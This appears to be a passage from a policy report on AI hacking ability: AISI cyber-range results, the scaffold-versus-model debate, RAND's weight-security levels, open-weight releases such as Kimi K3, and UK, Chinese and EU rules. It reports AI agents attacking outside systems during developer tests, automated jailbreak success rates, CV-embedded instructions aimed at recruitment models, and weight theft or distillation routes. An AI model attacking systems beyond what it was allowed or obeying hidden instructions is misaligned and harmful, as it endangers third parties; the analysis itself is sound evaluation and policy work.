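### What the ranges leave out

The ranges' main limitation is that no one defends the network. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

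The Zero Energy results answer only part of that question, because the range had automated protection but no security staff watching the network or responding to the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which might have been long enough for an alert team to notice and disconnect a machine. Many organisations have no such team, and tests on these ranges can't measure how often one would act in time.

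The simulated network was also unusual. It was small and had no cloud services or real users. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

A setup error also made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers acknowledging that the models had in effect started from inside a compromised network. The next version will test starts from outside and inside separately. Until then, the results are better evidence of what a model can do after a break-in than of whether it can break in.

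The test probably understates the danger in other ways. No human expert steered the models, and AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could raise their scores. It regards the published scores as a minimum.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, tested the same model in a different way, by setting it to attack real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite", so GPT-6 Astra's success in every run on one hardened network does not mean it would succeed against every hardened target.

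### From test results to official warnings

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier AI. They wrote that cyber risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). In May, AISI had used the same phrase, "months, not years", for its doubling times. The agencies may not have taken the phrase from AISI, but they were describing the same problem. An organisation that reviews its risks every two or three years will be planning against models several generations old.

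The NCSC's annual report of 3 November warned Britain more specifically to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed the expected rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, not on new methods of attack. He said attackers could now find and exploit these weaknesses on a far larger scale.

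The NCSC's observations of live attacks supported him at the time. Since September it had seen a marked increase in attacks using agent frameworks, many originally made for security testing, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. None of the attacks exploited a new vulnerability. The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to hosted ones from illegal resellers, and either choice makes it harder for a developer to identify them.

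AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published a warning alongside them. He called the results a significant step up and advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

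Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The tests alone do not establish this. He based it on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds, and Infosecurity Magazine reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The argument is reasonable, because a model that can get through a well-secured network without defenders can probably get through some poorly secured ones. However, it depends on the NCSC's knowledge of British networks, which outsiders cannot check as they can the number of test runs.

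Haigh's forecast about open-weight models is less certain. He predicted that abilities like Astra's would probably be openly available during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025, but AISI cautioned that this narrowing did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The jump to the Astra models came after both of those.

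TRT Haber reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had received the Zero Energy findings before he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was nearing a tipping point. He was mainly concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human control. He also disclosed that AI tools had enabled the recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which took some of its services offline, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities had not yet determined who was responsible.

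Burnham added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown of the reports. Some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI after the earlier warnings.

### Does the ability belong to the model?

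Headlines about Zero Energy credited a model with breaking into the network. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) object to reading such tests this way. They argue that hacking ability belongs to the model, the test and the scaffold together. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory.

For their main experiment, the researchers used a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate security flaws. To find the flaws, they used a model with 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. In the full version of the system, conventional software searched the code for risky patterns, ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared, and checked whether it crashed. Several copies of the model read the code and suggested further inputs. The system found all nine flaws in about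 four minutes.

The researchers then removed the pattern search and the prepared inputs and counted only what the model achieved itself. Its score for triggering flaws fell from 9 of 9 to 0 of 9. It pointed to the right line of code for two flaws, which is a more generous measure. The first score therefore depended on ordinary security tools and did not measure the model's own ability.

Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the scaffold over five versions against these same nine flaws, so they accept that the perfect score means little by itself. They focus on the gap between the two scores, since the model and the program stayed the same. As further support, they cite AgentFlow, a system that searches for better scaffolds. Its developers compared scaffolds around a single model on 89 tasks, and success rates ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

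A second experiment suggests that measures of safeguards can also be misleading. The researchers made 225 automated jailbreak attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge scored 40 percent of them as successful. A person who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61 percent and the reader's was 46 percent. Only one person read the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but three automated graders with a stricter scoring guide also found GPT-4o much easier to misuse than Claude Sonnet 4.

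Riegler and colleagues' small-model experiment cannot show whether scaffolds matter more than models, because they never varied the model's size. They say they cannot tell whether a larger model would have managed without help. AISI's results partly answer that question. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and both Astra models succeeded, so if AISI used the same scaffold for all three, the model made the difference. The Astra models also built some of their own tools during the attack, so strong models seem able to do some of the system-building that people must do for weak ones.

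AISI would probably accept much of the objection, since it discloses the token limits, the missing defenders and the router error, and notes that its simple scaffold understates what models can do. Rules based on such results tend to omit these details. If a law imposed duties on the developer of any model able to solve The Last Ones, it would have to specify the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. Otherwise, two honest testers could disagree about whether a model was covered. Mythos Preview solved the test in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens, and might have solved it in none with a tenth of that.

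Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. A developer's own test shows only the minimum the model can do, because someone with a better scaffold may get more out of it. They concede that this uncertainty also supports restriction, since a developer who cannot know the upper limit has good reason to be careful about who gets access. They want developers to publish their test conditions, and they would place a further duty to assess on whoever assembles the whole system.

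That further duty would apply to evaluators, companies that build products on models, and buyers who rely on the scores. Riegler and colleagues do not expect criminals to comply with it. It is less clear what the duty would mean for people who publish an agent framework such as Cairn, which a hacker used against online shops in the autumn of 2026. These publishers know their software better than the model's developer does, but they cannot see who downloads it or which model the user connects to it.

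### What Britain asks, and of whom

Most of the NCSC's advice is for the owners of networks. Haigh told them to take systems off the internet that don't need to be there, fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and watch constantly for intruders. He also told them to disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, use passkeys where possible, and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. Fixing flaws within hours is hard for a small firm, but the speed of the PaperCut attacks in August shows why he chose that standard.

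Britain's 2025 AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is a voluntary code for organisations that build and run AI systems on keeping those systems secure. The government intended it to become the basis of a global standard, according to DCNN's *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*, and the European standards body ETSI has since adopted a standard based on the code. The code mainly concerns AI as a target, so it does little about the use of AI to carry out attacks, which is the danger AISI measures on its ranges.

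The requests to frontier developers are more recent and less precise. In August 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside systems during developers' tests, the NCSC called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for unexpected events. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four international "guardrails" that Burnham proposed in November. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

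Burnham hopes that the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, will agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis. Before that, AISI is to publish proposed technical standards for discussion. Britain is working internationally partly because capable models are openly distributed, which also limits what any duty on hosted models can achieve. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that this open distribution makes it impossible for Britain to be an "isolated island".

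The government will also spend £60 million on the first stage of a planned National Cyber Shield and £70 million on a new centre to deal with vulnerabilities, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. The NCSC imagines some AI agents searching the country's systems for weaknesses and others stopping attacks as they happen. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout supports the idea but warns that a wrong automatic response in a hospital or power station could do as much damage as an attack. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether anyone will fix the weaknesses a national scanner finds.

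Britain still had no law specific to frontier models in autumn 2026. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". As an immediate measure, he announced that AISI would publish the areas where it wanted progress on technical standards.

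Narayan compared the present with the early nineteenth century, when factory laws achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. For frontier AI, Britain has set up inspectors before passing such laws. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts and about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models or models without their safeguards. It has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. The Prime Minister has offered companies independent evaluation, which they can decline.

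## Protecting model weights: RAND's security levels and the limit set by open models

AISI switches off a model's cyber safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. A thief who copies the model's weights can also remove those safeguards, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives this as the reason for guarding capable models. Stealing the weights therefore gives the thief a tool for attacking others, which links the two dangers that governments cite.

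The best-known study of how to prevent the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND concentrates on the weights because they are the product of all the money, data and computing power that went into training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief pays only to run the model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

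Attackers can misuse a model without stealing it, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed. Anthropic could close that group's accounts, but a thief with a copy of the model can run attacks unobserved for as long as the hardware lasts. The thief might also get a model the developer has not released. These advantages matter most to attackers who value secrecy and can afford a data centre, which means states and perhaps the largest criminal groups.

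### RAND's classes of attacker and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and compared their views with records of real attacks. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons, and divided attackers into five classes by their resources. The experts then rated how likely each class was to succeed with each method in a single operation, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security.

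RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes of attacker. A defensive measure belongs to the lowest level at which the attacker scores above 1 for the attack method it counters. Suppose the experts give criminals a 1 for eavesdropping on a data centre's stray electronic signals and an intelligence agency a 3. Shielding against eavesdropping then belongs at the intelligence agency's level, and a company worried only about criminals can do without it. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers.

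| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login step, regular updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated machines for the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats |
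| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, formal verification of key hardware |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND expects state attackers to know of many unreported software flaws, so a defender has to assume that some layers will fail.

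The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the sheer size of the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, while their answers are short pieces of text. If S is the size of the weights and r is the fastest rate at which the hardware lets data out, the time needed to copy them is at least:

t = S / r

At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, which gives guards some time to notice. At ten kilobytes per second, it takes more than three years. But the company must still send answers to customers. If ten thousand customers each receive 200 bytes of text per second, the service needs two megabytes per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would need less than six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting transfer speeds. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others expected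 it to hurt legitimate customers without stopping theft.

### What the strongest levels would cost and require

RAND describes what a company would have to give up to reach the levels, but does not estimate their financial cost. From SL4 upwards, the company cannot rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. Work becomes slower and less convenient. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

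RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It did not believe standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the measures would take years to put in place, and a developer would probably need help from national security agencies. Security would also take priority over keeping the service running. If a critical system failed, for example, engineers might not be allowed to connect an outside device to diagnose the fault.

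The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator could therefore base a fairly precise duty on the lower levels but would have much less support for a detailed list at the top two. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

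### Work on the levels since 2024

Later work has tried to make the top level achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for a centre for running models that includes "data diodes", devices that let data travel in only one direction. The researchers think developers could build it with proven technology, but they recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because its software is fixed and its connections are limited. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn the top level into a standard, calls for requirements that developers can update and that preserve their productivity.

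Knowledge of how to build better models is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to this knowledge. An employee can pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation, so isolating the weights doesn't protect the insights. A rival that obtains them still has to pay for training but may get a comparable model much sooner.

RAND also studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It identified four necessary elements: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The five levels only outline the requirements, so a government that wanted to make them compulsory would have to fill in the details and provide the other three elements.

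In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that no company can deal with state attackers alone. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence with developers and help pay for security that a company could not justify commercially. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for security firms that could profit from some of the recommendations. Still, their argument is consistent with RAND's conclusion about SL5, and it suggests that a duty to stop the strongest states would be unfair to developers unless governments helped them.

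### Access to Mythos without theft

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without stealing its weights. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because of the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private online chat group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company, helped them guess where to find the model online.

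The group reportedly built simple websites with Mythos and did not use it for attacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

The group did not need the resources of a state, because one of its members was already an insider. RAND introduces protection against insiders only at SL3, and it warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. But even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped the group, because they used the model through a working connection to Anthropic's service. RAND's study does not cover misuse of such connections. The damage is easier to limit than after a theft of the weights, since Anthropic can cancel the credentials and check what the users did.

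### Copying a model through its outputs

RAND includes model extraction and distillation among its 38 methods, although distillation means training a model on another model's answers without obtaining its weights. The copy may lack some of the original's abilities, but it is stored on the copier's own servers and the original developer can't switch it off.

At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many requests a customer can make with one set of credentials. Someone trying to copy a model can get around this by opening more accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. A developer has to compare accounts to recognise such copying,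 as Anthropic did with the split-up tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and its accusation relies on its own records.

Safeguards against misuse may also give some protection against copying. If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few exploits for another model to learn from. This might explain why an imitation could be good at ordinary programming but much weaker at hacking.

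### Matching security to capability at Google DeepMind

Developers have to decide which security level each model needs. Google DeepMind's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In February 2025, the company began recommending a security level for each of these points, and it presented these recommendations as the minimum that the whole industry should apply (Google DeepMind, 2025).

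Google recommended only Security Level 2 for models that would give attackers substantial help with hacking, reasoning that cyber defences can adapt. It set higher levels for automated AI research. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the framework's September 2025 version required Security Level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

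The cyber recommendation is now out of date. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026, raised the standard for misuse risks, including cyber, to a new "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, this adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. RAND addresses those attackers at SL3, so the new level appears to overlap with much of SL3. The extent of the overlap is hard to judge because in 2025 Google DeepMind had adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures.

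Defences against cyberattacks can adapt to some extent. Software makers can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, and AI can help them find flaws before attackers do, whereas people can't be protected so quickly against a new disease. A stolen hacking model also loses some of its value as defenders and rival models catch up. But the damage from a stolen model that automates AI research might grow over time, because the thief could use it to build better models.

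However, defenders have to know what they are adapting to, and a thief who keeps quiet gives them no warning. The attackers most likely to want to obtain a powerful hacking model secretly are intelligence agencies, which neither the old nor the new cyber standard is meant to stop. The argument that defences will adapt therefore applies better to a public release than to a theft. Many organisations also leave known flaws open for months, and even a fast adaptation can come too late for the first victims, as happened in the PaperCut attacks.

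The distinction may also become less important as models improve, because a model that is very good at programming may reach both the cyber and the AI research thresholds. All of a model's abilities are in the same weights, so the company then has to protect those weights at the higher of the two security levels. A low security level for cyber abilities matters only for models that reach the cyber threshold but not the AI research thresholds.

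Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company do less than it recommends. The company may accept security below the recommended level if that security matches what others apply to similar models, and it may publish the weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google DeepMind justifies this flexibility partly by pointing out that some protections help society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Securing one company's model does little good if a competitor leaves an equally capable model unprotected. But if every company measures itself against the others, standards can fall across the industry even while each company keeps its commitments.

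*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that problem in several companies' frameworks. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so their actual security could be better or worse. The wording matters because the EU's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier AI both rely on such frameworks.

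### How Kimi K3 performed

All of this applies only if the developer wants to keep the weights secret. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it said it planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability before then and published a preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

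The main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to build a working exploit. It gets credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program or gaining control over parts of its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target.

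| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, so its 32 percent score comes entirely from partial progress, not from building a third of the exploits. An attacker who wanted a finished exploit for Chrome would have got much more from the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would fit the possibility that distilled models gain little hacking ability from models that refuse hacking requests, but AISI and CAISI do not give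 a cause.

The results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, are closer. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from before March 2026. This fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's single complete run is weaker evidence, because one success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The run does show that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network on its own once it has access.

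AISI and CAISI also placed the models on a common scale of overall hacking ability, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 percent of the time. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models took a wider set of tests.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. An ordinary attacker using a hosted American model would have to get past those safeguards, so the comparison makes the closed models look more useful to such an attacker than they are. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so an attacker using it may not need to bypass any.

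### What publication changes

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. After that, no security level could keep the model from an attacker, and the licence is unlikely to deter a criminal. RAND excludes published models from its recommendations because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

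A duty to guard weights therefore has limited use unless a government also considers who may publish them. Otherwise, the law could forbid a developer to keep a model on a badly protected server but allow it to post the same model online. RAND leaves open whether a model should be published but thinks the decision should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. A national rule on publication would also have little effect on developers in other countries.

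Open models also limit how long it is worth guarding a closed one. Suppose someone steals a model two months after its release, and an equally capable open model appears four months later. For those four months, the thief has something he couldn't have downloaded. That could be enough time to do a great deal of harm, and the advantage would last longer for abilities in which open models are further behind, such as writing finished exploits. But a government can't expect security at one company to stop an ability from ever becoming widely available.

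Publishing a model's weights still leaves a few points of control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a full copy is 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight, and running it requires far more than a laptop. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open models, observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. A cloud company might notice a customer running attacks from its machines, but it would be less likely to notice a state or criminal group that used hardware it owned.

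### What defenders gain from open models

The features that make an open model hard to police also help defenders. A hospital investigating an intrusion can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Its security staff can also use the model to examine malicious code, which a hosted model might refuse to do if it mistook them for attackers. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models when it fended off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

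Governments have another reason to want open-weight models. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after the United States imposed export controls on them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that depend on foreign AI for cyber defence, because nobody can revoke a copy a country already holds. They consider this hedge more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to political pressure. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would still have a weaker model than the best ones, and would depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

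Whether publishing model weights helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly defenders use the models. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find and fix many. But keeping weights closed would not give every defender a better model, since companies such as Anthropic offer their strongest hacking models only to chosen partners. Small firms and poorer countries are the most likely to have only open models or none at all.

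### How China's rules treat the risk

China has rules that bear on both dangers, though the main ones do not cover publishing weights. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their systems against intrusion and data theft, and bans supplying programs made for breaking into networks. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, under which the state is to support AI research and computing infrastructure and improve risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets a direction for policy but does not specify a level of protection for weights.

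The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services place more specific duties on companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. These duties apply to public services, so they give the authorities little control over someone abroad who downloads the weights and runs the model privately.

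Chinese officials recognise the danger. A national standards committee's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, lists the theft of a model's parameters and the use of AI to automate cyberattacks as risks. But China benefits from open release, which lets its companies win users abroad even where their models trail American ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after two foreign governments had reported that the model could complete a simulated attack and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

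## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: both duties in one law

The European Union has a binding law that covers both the misuse and the theft of models, whereas Britain relies on developers' cooperation and China's main AI rules do not cover the publication of weights. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted this law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as a common set of rules for AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. A voluntary Code of Practice details how developers of the most capable models can comply.

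### Three cybersecurity duties

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems used for certain purposes, such as selecting job applicants, and safety components of products like medical devices. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must make it resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves. Article 15 mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. For example, the provider of a recruitment system must guard against applicants who hide instructions in their CVs telling the system to rank them first.

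AI is the target in this case, and the likely victims are the other applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the reason for the high-risk rules. It lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias and unpredictable behaviour. Many products are already subject to safety rules, and the AI Act adds requirements that address these risks.

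Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by testing them as an adversary would, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". For cybersecurity, this duty mainly concerns AI as a tool of attack. Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the Act and give its reasons, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. It links the risks to a model's capabilities, its reach and the conditions of misuse. It also refers to offensive cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

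Article 55(1)(d) adds a duty to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. As in Article 15, AI is the target, but the reason for protecting it is different. In recital 115, legislators connect this protection to the systemic risks of "malicious use or attacks" and mention accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures. Like Google DeepMind in its framework, they are therefore concerned with what a thief could do with the model, not only with the developer's loss.

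| Provision | Who has the duty | AI's role | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Target | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Tool, among other risks | August 2025 |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Target | August 2025 |

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

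The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard therefore rises as models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must be able to spread at scale, for example from one model to the thousands of products that other companies build on it.

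This definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested yet, so legislators added a presumption based on the computation used in training. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

A chip that performed a quadrillion operations per second would need about 317 years to reach this number, but ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. Engineers often estimate a language model's training computation with a rule of thumb:

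C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the threshold.

The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the arguments are "sufficiently substantiated" (EY, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of users.

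The computation used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger because it doesn't show what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security rules warned about this in a statement accompanying the Safety and Security chapter. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, many far from the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, create a fast way to contest the presumption and explore measures based on capability.

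AISI's cyber ranges measure hacking ability more directly than the computation threshold does, but they can only test a model that already exists, and the results depend on the scaffold and token budget. The threshold lets a company calculate in advance whether it will have to notify the Commission. It makes sense as a signal for closer examination, provided the Commission quickly releases models from the duties if they turn out to add little risk.

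Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from these rules. The Act reduces documentation duties for free and open-source models, unless they carry systemic risk. Moonshot, for example, would have to assess Kimi K3 if it offered the model in the EU and the model met the Act's definition of a model with systemic risk.

### What signing the Code means

Independent experts took nine months to draft the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55 lets these providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a European standard is available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and greater legal certainty than providers that show compliance in other ways.

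Following the Code gives a company only limited certainty that it has complied with the Act. According to the objectives reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Legislators confirmed in the Omnibus that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage a company gets by following an official European standard. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but has to find its own way to show that it meets them.

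### From hacking ability to a release decision

Imagine a company that has signed the Code and trained a model called Larch using 3 × 10^25 operations. Larch is unusually good at programming, and the company plans to sell access to it online.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by letting people with little skill carry out attacks or by helping skilled attackers do more damage. Examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation.

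The company first writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using Larch to break into hospitals. It then looks for evidence from outside its own tests, including past incidents and forecasts. The campaigns of 2026 would be relevant because they show which tools criminals combine with a model and which stages of an attack they automate.

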